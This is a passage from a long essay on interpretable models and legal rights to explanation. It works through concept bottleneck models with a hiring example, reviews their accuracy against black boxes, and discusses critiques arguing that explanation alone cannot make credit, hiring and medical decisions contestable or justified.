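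Outsiders could do the search instead, but they need the data. Researchers were able to build the three rules and the Duke model because they could use records from Florida and from FICO. Few lenders publish their records. A regulator would also have to define "the same performance". If the simple model's AUC must at least equal the best, the ban would still allow a black box that beats the EBM by 0.002. If a gap of 0.01 is acceptable, the EBM would be good enough on all four credit datasets.

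Companies also object that people will game a published model. Rudin replies that gaming is a sign of bad design, since whatever improves a credit score should also make someone a better borrower. Paying off debts does both. But Rudin also says that purely predictive models do not claim to show what causes an outcome. A borrower might therefore raise their score by changing a feature that is only correlated with repayment, without becoming more likely to repay.

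### Long models that are simple only in form

An EBM adds a curve for each feature and a surface for each selected pair of features. The addition is easy to follow, but 23 features form 253 possible pairs, and each surface can be intricate. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that in practice the contours are so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against domain knowledge. Koike's alternative allows only a simple, lopsided bell shape for each pair. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as additive models with pairs.

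Engineers can also shorten a model after training it. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) recommends training the most accurate EBM first and then letting experts remove or add terms, even if the result is less accurate. Readability in this stronger sense does reduce accuracy, although the loss may be small.

Rudin also answers that the reasons for a decision can be short even when the model is long. A lender might have hundreds of rules, each sufficient for refusal, such as "at least four bad past accounts" or "a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts". It needs to show the applicant only one rule that applies to her, and that rule is an actual reason for the refusal. If two rules apply, however, the lender has to name both, or she may fix one problem and still be refused. A regulator who wants to know how the lender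 treats people in general would still have to read all the rules.

### Images and free text

Scorecards and rule lists need meaningful features. A single pixel of an X-ray is not meaningful, and a single word of a job application often is not either. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage on such raw data. As an example of what can go wrong, Rudin describes an X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. Rudin concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed the problem.

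For images, Rudin proposes networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, such a network might match its head, throat and feathers with those of a sparrow in the training pictures and add up the weighted similarities. The network actually uses these comparisons to reach its answer, and the early versions were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. But the network also learns what counts as similar, so a person can see that it matched two throats without knowing whether it did so because of colour, shape or lighting.

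An older solution for free text is to have people decide what to extract from it. The New York project used written repair tickets as well as accounting records, and its most accurate models relied on a few meaningful features that the team had built from such material. An employer could likewise reduce each CV to years of experience and a list of qualifications, then apply a scorecard. The scorecard would be readable, but an applicant could still lose out because the software misread her CV or because her best achievement did not fit any of the features.

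## The case for models that decide through human-defined concepts

An employer can decide with a scorecard if each CV is reduced to a few meaningful features, but a person or a program has to extract those features first. A concept bottleneck model learns to extract them. It turns an image or a text into values for a short list of concepts, properties that people have named and can recognise, and computes its decision from those values alone. Researchers tried this in 2009 for recognising faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks and named it.

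### How the model reaches a decision

A concept predictor g takes the input x, such as the pixels of an X-ray, and outputs a value for each of k concepts. A decision function f takes only those k values and produces the output:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)=f(g(x))$$

For a knee X-ray, ĉ might contain values for "narrowed joint space" and "bone spur", and ŷ is the severity of the arthritis. The function f is usually a weighted sum, so it works like a scorecard with concepts in place of features. The predictor g is usually a large neural network that people can't interpret. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on these models, calls this selective interpretability, meaning that people can follow the reasoning from the concepts onwards but not how the model found the concepts.

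To build such a model, engineers can take an ordinary network, resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and train each unit to match its concept. They need training examples that people have labelled with both the outcome and the concepts. Once in use, the model predicts the concepts itself. A person who disagrees with a predicted concept can overwrite it and have the model recompute the output from the concepts, which is called an intervention. Some other networks predict concepts only as a by-product, so overwriting those predictions doesn't affect the decision.

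### A rejected job applicant

Suppose that a hiring model reads a CV and predicts three concepts, each on a scale from 0 (absent) to 1 (present).

| Concept | Value predicted from the CV | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant experience | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Required licence | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Long career gap | 0.7 | −1.0 | −0.70 |
| Constant | | | −1.50 |
| Total | | | −0.45 |

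The model converts the total into a probability of 0.39 that the candidate is suitable. The employer interviews people above 0.5, so it rejects her. But she does hold the licence. When a recruiter changes the licence value from 0.2 to 1, the licence contributes 2.00, the total rises to 1.15 and the probability rises to 0.76, which is enough for an interview.

The employer could have written the central part of its rejection letter directly from the table:

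> The main elements of the decision were that our system found signs of a long career gap and little evidence of the required licence. It would have recommended you for an interview if it had found the licence. If you hold the licence, you can send us a copy and we will recalculate your score.

The opening sentence states the main elements of the decision, as Article 86 of the AI Act requires. Compared with an ideal candidate, she lost 1.6 points on the licence, 0.7 on the gap and only 0.15 on experience. The second sentence gives a counterfactual explanation that anyone with the table can check. Another is that without the career gap, her total would have been 0.25 and her probability 0.56, also enough for an interview.

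The last sentence contains a fact she can dispute. Huang and Grote's rejected applicant could not tell from a counterfactual whether the software had misread a degree, but here the misreading appears as a row in the table. She can also dispute the reasoning, for example by arguing that a gap spent raising children should not lose her any points.

Most neural networks that match CVs to jobs offer less informative explanations. *A challenge-based survey of e-recruitment recommendation systems* (2022) describes explanations that highlight words according to how much attention the network gave them. Highlighting the word "nurse" doesn't show whether the network concluded that the applicant has a licence, lacks one or once worked alongside nurses.

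The table still doesn't show why the model predicted 0.2. The CV may have listed the licence under an unfamiliar abbreviation or not mentioned it. Knab and colleagues point out that a low value can mean weak evidence for a concept, evidence against it or no information at all. An employer that can't tell which of these applies should ask about the licence before rejecting anyone over it.

The counterfactual is also less reliable as advice to the applicant than as grounds for disputing the decision. Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model, not a fact in the world. If the applicant had no licence, earned one and added it to her CV, she would get the predicted result only if g detected the licence.

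### Independent, sequential and joint training

Engineers can train the two functions in three ways, and the choice affects both accuracy and how useful corrections are. In independent training, they train g to reproduce the human concept labels and separately train f to predict the outcome from those labels. In the hiring example, f learns how much a licence matters from labels that record who has one.

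In sequential training, they train g first and then train f on g's predictions. If g often misses licences, f can learn to rely on them less. In joint training, they adjust both functions together to minimise a weighted sum of two kinds of error:

$$\min_{f,g}\sum_i\Bigl[L_Y\bigl(f(g(x_i)),y_i\bigr)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}L_C\bigl(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

L_Y measures the error in the final output for training example i, and L_C measures the error in concept j. With a large λ, the concept values stay close to the human labels. As λ approaches zero, those labels lose their influence on training and the model becomes an ordinary black box.

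Joint training can improve accuracy because g may adjust its version of a concept to suit the decision. This also lets the "licence" value carry information that its name does not describe, a problem known as concept leakage. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that independent training on yes-or-no concept values makes a model much more resistant to leakage but significantly less accurate. An employer that has to explain its rejections may still prefer independent training, because f's weights then refer to the concepts as the labellers understood them.

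### The knee X-ray and bird experiments of 2020

Koh and colleagues tested all three methods on two tasks. One dataset had 36,369 knee X-rays, with arthritis grades from 0 to 3 and ten clinical concepts assessed by radiologists. The other had 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The results are now mainly of historical interest because image networks have improved a great deal.

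| Training | Error in knee grade | Species wrong | Bird attributes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Black box | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The knee column gives the root mean square error, in grades. On this task the concept models did at least as well as the black box, and the sequential one matched it with only about a quarter of the data. The task favours concept models because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. On birds, joint training lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and the other methods lowered it by more than six.

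The black box did not output any bird attributes, so to get the 9.3% figure, Koh and colleagues trained simple classifiers afterwards to find the attributes in its internal layers. These classifiers made about three times as many mistakes as the concept models, which is an argument for training a model on the concepts from the start.

The researchers simulated interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the labels in the dataset. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model had the lowest error once all ten were correct. But in a joint model with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly less accurate. If an employer used such a model, accepting an applicant's proof of her licence might move her score in the wrong direction.

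The X-ray models used a small neural network for f. When Koh and colleagues replaced it with a weighted sum, which is easier to read, corrections helped less, and the researchers could not explain why. On the bird task, f was a weighted sum, and accuracy improved substantially only after they had corrected several groups of attributes. These figures also depend on every correction being right, so they don't show how much real radiologists or recruiters would improve the results.

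Koh and colleagues also tested the models with misleading backgrounds, pasting each bird species onto one type of scenery for training and a different type for testing. The black box misidentified the species 62.7% of the time, compared with 48 to 50% for the concept models. Several species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the concept predictor is trained on that attribute against many backgrounds and is less likely to associate it with any one of them. The advantage would disappear if a concept always appeared against the same background.

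### When nobody has labelled the concepts

The main drawback of the original design is the labelling it requires. To train the hiring model, an employer would need people to read thousands of CVs and record who had relevant experience, a licence or a career gap. A lecture in the University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) course presents two ways to reduce this work.

A post-hoc concept bottleneck starts from an already trained network. For each concept, engineers compare examples that have it with examples that don't, and find the direction in the network's internal representation that separates them. Only these examples need concept labels, and they can come from another dataset. The engineers then place a readable f on top of the concept scores. This new f makes the decisions, so the method is not a post-hoc explanation, despite its name.

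A label-free bottleneck needs no human labels. Engineers ask a language model to list the most important features for recognising each category. A second model, trained on pictures and text together, scores how well each picture matches each feature, and g learns to reproduce those scores. This saves the work of labelling, but the employer no longer chooses the criteria. A language model asked what makes a good candidate might list "attended a well-known university", and the employer would have to notice and remove it.

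Developers can also find the concepts first and name them afterwards. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) use software to break a network's internal activity into thousands of recurring patterns. They then add patterns one at a time, choosing the one that best accounts for the remaining differences between the concept model and a black box trained on the same task. On pictures of everyday objects, one selected pattern responded to toothed chains and improved the recognition of chainsaws. Automated tools then propose names for the patterns, and Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check them.

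This method copies the black box's mistakes along with its knowledge. If the black box has learned to favour applicants from certain postcodes, the selection process will search for a pattern that reproduces that preference. A reviewer at least has a reasonable chance of noticing the preference in a list of a few dozen concepts.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

The design assumes that, once the concepts are known, nothing else in the input would improve the prediction. This assumption fails for the hiring model if the job also requires Spanish, because the model has no concept for languages. The model then becomes less accurate, or one of its other concept values ends up including information about languages.

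Engineers can add a channel that carries information directly from the input to the decision, but the explanation then covers only part of the decision. Suppose this channel subtracts 2.0 from the applicant's total for unnamed reasons. Her score starts at −2.45, and correcting the licence raises it only to −0.85, so the employer still rejects her. The employer's letter could no longer promise that the licence would have been enough without accounting for a number the employer can't explain. Koh and colleagues also warn that the channel may detect the licence directly from the input, in which case correcting the named value corrects only part of the mistake.

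Concept embeddings avoid the separate channel by giving each concept more room. Instead of one number, the model learns two lists of numbers for each concept, one for when it is present (c⁺) and one for when it is absent (c⁻), and mixes them according to the predicted probability p:

$$\hat c_j=\hat p_j\,c_j^{+}+(1-\hat p_j)\,c_j^{-}$$

A recruiter can still intervene by setting the probability to 1 or 0. But the licence no longer has a single weight, and the lists may contain details of the CV that have little to do with licences. The employer gains accuracy but can no longer write its letter from a table like the one above.

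Two related designs don't limit the model to deciding from a list of concepts. Concept whitening, which Zhi Chen, Yijie Bei and Cynthia Rudin proposed in 2020, rearranges a layer of a network so that each chosen concept lies along its own axis, but the network can still use the other axes. Prototype models, such as Rudin's networks that match parts of birds, need no concept labels, but according to the Cambridge course, such prototypes are of little use for language.

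### When the model is unsure about a concept

An ordinary concept bottleneck gives an explanation for every prediction, even when the concept values are little better than guesses. *Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso, 2022), from J.P. Morgan, describes a concept predictor that also predicts the final outcome directly. When its confidence in the concepts is high, f makes the decision from them as usual. Otherwise, the system uses the direct prediction and gives no explanation.

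This keeps accuracy up when many training examples lack concept labels, but it is poorly suited to laws that require reasons, because the people whose cases are hardest for the model would get a decision without an explanation. An employer could instead use the same switch to pass those cases to a recruiter. Knab and colleagues mention this kind of selective deferral as a use for concept uncertainty.

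For CVs, the test of confidence would also have to check each concept separately. Lockhart and colleagues worked with tasks such as deciding whether a handwritten digit is odd, where the concepts are the ten digits and exactly one applies. They count the model as confident if its highest concept value exceeds 0.75. The hiring model would pass because of its 0.9 for relevant experience, even though its value for the career gap was uncertain and its value for the licence was wrong.

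Probabilistic versions of these models predict a range for each concept instead of a single value. If the range for "required licence" were wide, the recruiter would know to check that fact. Knab and colleagues note that nobody has systematically compared how well calibrated these estimates are.

### Language models with concept layers

More than 80% of the works that Knab and colleagues surveyed deal only with images, but text matters more for hiring and public benefits. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes several concept bottlenecks for text, many of which use a language model to propose the concepts. Most put a single concept stage near the output, but the paper's own method inserts concepts at several layers of the network. *Caption Bottleneck Models* replaces the list of values with ordinary sentences. One model describes the picture in words, and a separately trained classifier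 receives only that description.

The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a library of concepts by extracting hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merging them into more than 33,000 concepts. They trained software to label over a trillion tokens, or word fragments, of text with these concepts. They then placed a concept layer just before the model's output, so that the score for each possible next token is exactly the sum of contributions from the concepts and from an additional channel for everything the library doesn't cover.

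Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of comparable open models on average, although those models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. In smaller experiments, the performance loss from the concept layer did not grow with model size, and larger models routed more of each prediction through named concepts. According to Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), users can also suppress or amplify a concept without retraining the model.

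This shows that a concept layer can work inside a language model, which is stronger evidence than Leonelli had for proposing to confine the language model to reading documents. Steerling-8B attributes each stretch of text it generates to concepts, so it could show which concepts contributed to the word "reject" in an assessment of an applicant's CV. But there might be hundreds of these concepts, and part of the score could still come from the unnamed channel, so this doesn't yet give a rejected applicant her reasons. An employer that wants a short letter would do better to have a language model fill in values for three or four chosen concepts and use a weighted sum of them to make the decision.

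### Accuracy compared with black boxes

In their survey, Knab and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. They report that concept models matched or beat black boxes when every example had detailed, high-quality concept labels. The models lose accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Making the list longer or the function f more complicated recovers some of that accuracy but makes the model harder to read. They did not run their own benchmark, and they found that no standard one exists.

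*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) is a more useful source of current figures on images. It compares concept models with classifiers that use the same image network but have no concept layer. Stammer and colleagues made a similar comparison for text.

| Task | Black box | Concept model | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 kinds of object, older image network | 91.3% | 85.5% | Tapli and colleagues |
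| 100 kinds of object, newer image network | 96.6% | 96.1% | Tapli and colleagues |
| 365 kinds of place, older image network | 47.3% | 35.4% | Tapli and colleagues |
| Topic of a news article | 90.5% | 90.4% | Stammer and colleagues |
| Role of a sentence in a medical abstract | 76.1% | 76.0% | Stammer and colleagues |

The accuracy gap between the concept model and the black box depends heavily on the components. For the older network, scoring the concepts with a different model raised accuracy on objects from about 85.5% to 90.1%. With the best components, the concept model was within half a percentage point of the black box. The loss on places is much larger, perhaps because short phrases describe scenes less completely than they describe objects.

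High accuracy alone does not show that the concepts matter. Many label-free models use weighted sums for both g and f, which together are equivalent to a single weighted sum. Such a model scored more than 85% on the object task when Tapli and colleagues used random strings of letters as its "concepts". The concept models in their rows of the table avoid this fault, because g contains a step that is not a weighted sum.

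The text results used about 94 concepts for news and 100 for medical abstracts, far more than a rejection letter could list. One decision can depend on far fewer. In tests on images, Stammer and colleagues had the model use its concepts in order and stop once it was confident. It needed only two to recognise a gorilla, but 14 for a difficult picture of a polar bear. Skin lesions were harder, and the model needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its full accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%.

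None of these tests involved hiring, credit or benefits. The black box for text was a small classifier on top of a fixed language model, so a company with a better black box might lose more accuracy by switching to a concept model. But the results are good enough to justify extending Rudin's proposed duty to report from tables of features to images and text. A company that wants to use a black box on CVs could reasonably be required to show how much worse a concept model does on the same CVs.

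### Why the design suits legal demands

Supporters of concept-based models can argue that the alternatives are weak for images and free text, because a scorecard needs features that someone has already extracted and a feature attribution only assigns numbers to pixels or words. A concept-based model can give a reason such as "Our system found no licence", which an applicant can understand and dispute, as the GDPR requires.

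The design also makes it easier to give the actual reasons for a decision, as Regulation B requires. If f is a weighted sum with no extra channel, the score depends only on the concepts, so a list of those that lowered it most comes directly from the calculation. The employer can also recompute the total for any change in the concepts to show how a variation in a person's data would affect the result, as the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

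Concept models can also support the human oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires. A recruiter who distrusts a bare match score can only accept or ignore it, but with a concept model the recruiter can correct the licence and keep the rest. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, although mainly about a weakness of these models, presents them as well suited to joint decisions by people and software because people can make such corrections. Some versions also store a correction and reapply it to similar cases, so one applicant's complaint could help others whose licences the software had missed.

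The case is strongest where the decision criteria exist before the model is built. Koh and colleagues expected the design to work well in medicine because doctors often define a diagnosis by standard signs. Job advertisements that list requirements and laws that set conditions for a disability benefit also provide such criteria. If an agency's concepts match the legal conditions one by one, an official can connect each concept's value to a legal provision, a connection that a decision tree over raw data does not provide.

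The gain is smaller for ordinary lending, where inputs such as late payments and credit use already have names. According to the Cambridge course, it is often unclear what a concept would be in tabular data. A lender might use a concept model for free text, such as an applicant's explanation of a missed payment, and a scorecard for the rest.

The unreadable first stage remains the main legal weakness. The Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied" to a person's data, and that procedure arguably includes reading the CV. This may not matter much for the licence, because the applicant can prove she has it without knowing how the software missed it. But if the model had given her 0.4 for "relevant experience", she would have no document to send. She would need to know which jobs it had counted and why, and the table does not show this.

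Employers may also dispute whether they have to correct a concept. Colorado's right of correction, for example, covers facts but not predictions. Whether someone holds a licence is a fact, but the 0.2 in the table is a prediction about that fact. An employer could correct her file and still argue that it has no duty to change the 0.2 or recompute the decision.

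## The case that explanation is the wrong instrument

The applicant whose licence the software missed knows exactly what went wrong, but the employer can still refuse to recalculate her score. Some lawyers and computer scientists conclude from cases like hers that the law relies too heavily on explanation. They want organisations to test systems before using them, defend the criteria, let auditors in and reverse mistakes. Better explanation methods would not meet most of their objections, and several also apply to readable models.

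### Who has to do the work

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that a right to an explanation puts the work on the person least able to do it. A refused applicant has to find out that software made the decision, ask for an explanation, understand it, recognise a mistake and pursue a complaint, often with little time, money or expertise. Edwards and Veale called the belief that information alone gives people control a "transparency fallacy". *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* also cites their point that many people want the decision not to have happened, rather than an explanation of it.

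Complaints prompted by explanations might correct few mistakes. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a software fault makes a lender wrongly refuse 1,000 people. If 10% of them ask for an explanation, a fifth of those notice the fault and half of those complain, then 10 people get their loans. If the 1,000 are a tenth of the lender's refusals, a tester who compared 50 random refusals with the original documents would have a more than 99% chance of finding the fault. The lender could then correct all 1,000 decisions.

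Legal standards for explanations do little to reduce the burden on the people who receive them. Sovrano and colleagues note that an explanation can be legally adequate if it suits an "average" customer, and that it need not be in the recipient's own language if a different language is legally binding. A lender can therefore comply by sending an applicant a letter that the applicant cannot use.

Some harms also don't show up in any single case. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discriminatory treatment of families and the authorities relied on the results because the "computer said so". An accurate letter could have explained to each family why the tool flagged it, but not how often the tool flagged other kinds of family.

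Nannini (2024), in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, places Edwards and Veale among several scholars who would shift the work of scrutinising automated systems to experts. Organisations would assess a system's likely harms before using it, outside auditors would test it, and safeguards would continue throughout its use. But Nannini reports that Edwards and Veale themselves warned that transparency achieves little if regulators lack the expertise to examine complex systems. EU countries also differ in how well they equip their regulators. Moreover, an audit can establish that, say, 2% of refusals are wrong without identifying which people were wrongly refused.

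If a lender uses a scorecard only to write an applicant a private letter, she still has to read the letter, spot any mistake and complain. But a consumer group or a journalist can examine the rules once on behalf of everyone if the lender publishes the scorecard. Most post-hoc explanations don't allow this because they cover only a single case.

### A refusal that is explained and still unjustified

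Górski's objection is different and would stand even if every applicant had a lawyer. It rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which covers how a scientist arrived at a hypothesis, and the context of justification, which covers the evidence for it. Courts also keep the two apart. The parties expect a judgment to give the facts, the law and an argument that leads from them to the result, not a description of which neurons fired in the judge's brain. In Poland, an expert's opinion does not bind the court, and a judge cannot justify a ruling merely by noting that an expert reached that conclusion. Górski would hold a bank that relies on an outside credit score to a similar standard.

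Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with a pass mark of 60 that deducts 20 points from anyone with three or more online contacts who have defaulted on a loan. An applicant earns 70 points for her income and payment record but loses 20 because of her contacts, so she scores 50. The lender refuses her, sends her the whole calculation, and correctly tells her that it would have approved her without the deduction.

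This explanation is faithful, complete and easy to follow, but it doesn't show that the lender was entitled to make the deduction. Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Her friends' defaults are hard to fit into that description, even if they help predict whether she will default. The scorecard is an interpretable model, so the objection applies to such models as much as to SHAP scores.

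Górski gives an example of a technical explanation in which an age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. A lender that sent this figure could claim to have explained its decision, but the applicant still would not know why her age matters to repayment or whether the lender is allowed to use it. Górski calls such formal compliance without practical effect a "regulatory fiction". *The explanation dialogues*, which showed legal scholars the output of current explanation methods, offers some support for this view. Its results on compliance were mixed, and it did not identify one method that satisfied the GDPR.

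In Górski's view, a justification should set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connect them in an argument that both the applicant and a supervisor can examine. Górski also cites European guidelines on the GDPR, which ask why the categories of data are pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. No explanation method can compute the answers to those two questions. A letter that justified a refusal might read:

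> You asked to borrow €20,000 over four years, which would cost you about €480 a month. Your income is €2,100 a month, and your rent, living costs and existing loans come to €1,800. Our lending terms require the repayment to fit within what is left, and €300 is not enough.

The applicant can dispute the rule and every figure in the letter. But the letter would be worthless if the model had actually refused her because of her friends. Even if she proved that her rent was €250 lower, which would leave her €550 a month, the model would still refuse her.

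This is a real danger in Górski's proposal that language models could write the justifications from the case data and the output of explanation tools, supported by a layer of logical rules. Such a program might produce a sound argument for a decision that another program had made on different grounds. The comparison with judges doesn't remove the problem. A judge's written reasons matter even if the judge privately had other motives, because an appeal court can overturn the judgment when the reasons fail. A lender's justification could replace an explanation only if the refusal were also overturned when its stated reasons failed. Otherwise the applicant first needs a faithful account of the grounds, and then a defence of them.

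*An Uninterpretable Right* takes a harder line, calling rights to an explanation a reassuring but misleading response to a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. This criticism seems too pessimistic where a model's criteria match legal conditions one by one, as they could in an agency's concept model for a disability benefit. It is more convincing where a model uses whatever predicts the outcome, because making that model readable would reveal the mismatch but not repair it. Seeing the mismatch would still help the applicant with the unlucky friends, who can object to the deduction only because the lender told her about it.

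### What it takes to overturn a decision

Even an applicant who understands the decision and accepts the lender's criteria may be unable to show that the lender got her case wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats this problem formally. Like Huang and Grote, it separates contesting a decision from seeking recourse, but it defines the difference by whether the borrower would actually have repaid. A borrower who contests the decision maintains that she would have repaid in her existing circumstances, while one who seeks recourse accepts that she would not have, and wants to change those circumstances so that she both gets the loan and repays it.

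They compare three decisions:

$$d^*=y,\qquad d(x)=\mathbf{1}[\,p(x)>\tau\,],\qquad \hat d(\tilde x)=\mathbf{1}[\,\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau\,]$$

A decision of 1 means approval and 0 means refusal. The value of y is 1 if this borrower will repay, so d* is the decision a lender would make if it could see the future. The second decision, d(x), is the best a lender could make from her true features x. The lender would need to know the real probability p that people like her repay, and would approve everyone whose probability is above its threshold τ. The third is the actual decision, which uses the lender's estimated probability p̂ and its data about her, x̃, either of which may be wrong.

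A refusal is "normatively contestable" if it differs from d*, and "epistemically contestable" if it differs from d(x). Suppose the lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, and 85% of people with this borrower's features repay. If she is one of the 85%, the refusal misjudges her but still meets the lender's standard. If the true figure is 95%, the lender has broken its standard and should reverse the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues tie both definitions to the lender's own aims because most disputes end in negotiation, not in court, and a lender finds it harder to dismiss an argument based on principles it already accepts.

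### Why an odd explanation proves little

People often try to contest a decision by comparing an explanation with common sense. Suppose a lender refuses someone who earns €30,000 and tells her it would have approved her at €30,050. She replies that it should treat two such similar people alike. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that this rule has exceptions, since a lender may have good reason to distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. But even if the rule holds here, it shows only that one of the two decisions is wrong, and the lender could become consistent by refusing both people.

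Or suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have raised her predicted chance of repayment. If larger loans never make repayment more likely, and LIME's approximation is close enough, then the model's estimates are wrong for some people near her. But the model might have estimated 60% for her when the correct figure was 55%, and a lender that requires 90% would reject her either way. Freiesleben and colleagues call such findings errors "somewhere". Most models contain such errors, so finding one is a reason to look further but not to reverse a particular decision.

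The paper reaches a similar result for anchors, using the example of a person who objects that the model's rule overlooks something that should have been sufficient for approval. This example is less convincing. If some fact really were sufficient and were true of the applicant, the refusal would be wrong whatever the anchor showed, and her difficulty would be proving that the fact was sufficient.

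Freiesleben and colleagues direct these results at post-hoc methods, but the obstacle is that the applicant doesn't know the true probability p, not that the model is secret. Suppose a scorecard gives 10 points for a credit history of up to five years and 20 for a longer one. Anyone can see the jump at five years, but nobody can tell from the scorecard whether people just below the cutoff get too few points or people just above it get too many.

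### Evidence that could reverse a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could be enough. The most straightforward is proof that the data is wrong. If an applicant proves that the lender has the wrong figure for her credit use, and the model approves her with the correct figure, the lender can defend the refusal only by casting doubt on its own model. To find such errors, she needs to see her data and make limited queries of the kind Huang and Grote propose, which the paper calls "what-if" access. A published scorecard gives her this access automatically.

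An applicant can also produce relevant evidence that the model never considered. If software flags a student's work as cheating, for example, the student can show earlier drafts, handwritten notes or a document's version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker makes no more mistakes on average with additional evidence than without it. But their proof assumes that the decision-maker has the extra evidence about everyone. Real applicants submit only what helps them, so a lender that took every favourable document at face value could approve too many people. The lender also has no model that includes the new evidence, so the applicant has to argue how much it should change the decision.

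The third kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a lender repeats its training process 100 times, varying only largely arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point. The models perform equally well, but 70 refuse a particular applicant and 30 approve her. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a lender that picked one at random had at least a 30% chance of picking a wrong one, assuming her data are correct.

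This is a good reason to review her case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision than the paper implies. The figure is always the smaller of the two shares, so it can never exceed 50%. It would also be 30% for an applicant whom 70 models approved and 30 refused, but that applicant would have a much better complaint if the lender used one of the 30. A lender should report how many models fell on each side. Scorecards have the same problem.

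Freiesleben and colleagues accept that all this would be expensive. Lenders would have to train several models that each met fairness standards, answer queries that might expose trade secrets, and read whatever applicants sent in. They reply that it may be questionable whether an organisation should automate decisions it can't help people contest. They also argue that people in the EU already have rights to such evidence. The GDPR's right to express a view fits the submission of new documents well, and the Court of Justice's suggestion about varying a person's data gives some support for what-if access. A duty to train alternative models would go much further, and neither of the Court's two judgments on credit scoring requires it.

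The framework deliberately leaves out ethical objections to a decision, including discrimination. It might not help the woman who lost 20 points because of her friends. Her data were correct, alternative models might all use the same feature, and deducting the points might even improve the predictions. She objects to the criterion, so she needs Górski's justification rather than better evidence about her chance of repaying.

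### Proven accuracy in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that proven accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. Convincing theories have also led doctors to use harmful treatments. If a black box finds 90 of every 100 tumours and a readable model finds 85, insisting on the readable one means missing five more tumours in every 100 for the sake of an explanation.

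The argument depends on how people establish a system's accuracy. The X-ray network that relied on the word "portable" could have looked accurate in the hospitals that supplied its training images. London's reasoning requires testing a system where doctors will use it, which might expose such a fault without any explanation. It doesn't support post-hoc methods either, because a patient who can rely on a good trial doesn't need a list of SHAP scores.

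This argument is harder to apply to credit and hiring. A biopsy can confirm or refute a diagnosis, but a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Doctor and patient both want the right diagnosis, whereas a lender may prefer refusing ten good borrowers to accepting one bad one. Even in medicine, accuracy is not the only legal concern. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* argues that transparency has to meet higher standards for an individual patient than in fields such as public administration, and that consent and autonomy matter alongside better outcomes.

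London's argument applies against interpretable models only where they are less accurate. The accuracy gap on the TabArena credit data was so small that a lender would need evidence of a larger one before using this argument to defend a black box.

### Why individual reasons still matter

Critics of the sceptics mostly accept that explanation is not enough, but deny that anything else can replace it. According to Nannini, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right to an explanation on "informed self-advocacy". People who cannot simply leave the institutions they live under need to know how those institutions make decisions, so that they can follow the rules, represent their own interests and hold the people in charge to account. An auditor can report that a benefits agency's error rate is low, but can't argue an individual claimant's case for her.

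*Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* argues that a good explanation can help justify a decision. It should show that a change within the applicant's control would have brought a better result, and that changing an irrelevant characteristic would not have. A lender might tell a woman that it would have approved her with €2,000 less debt, and that it would have refused a man with the same record. This partly answers Górski, because it gives the applicant a reason to think the decision was fair, not just an account of how it was made. But if part-time work lowers the score and more women than men work part-time, the model can still disadvantage women even when the statement about sex is true. Someone would have to compare many applicants to detect this.

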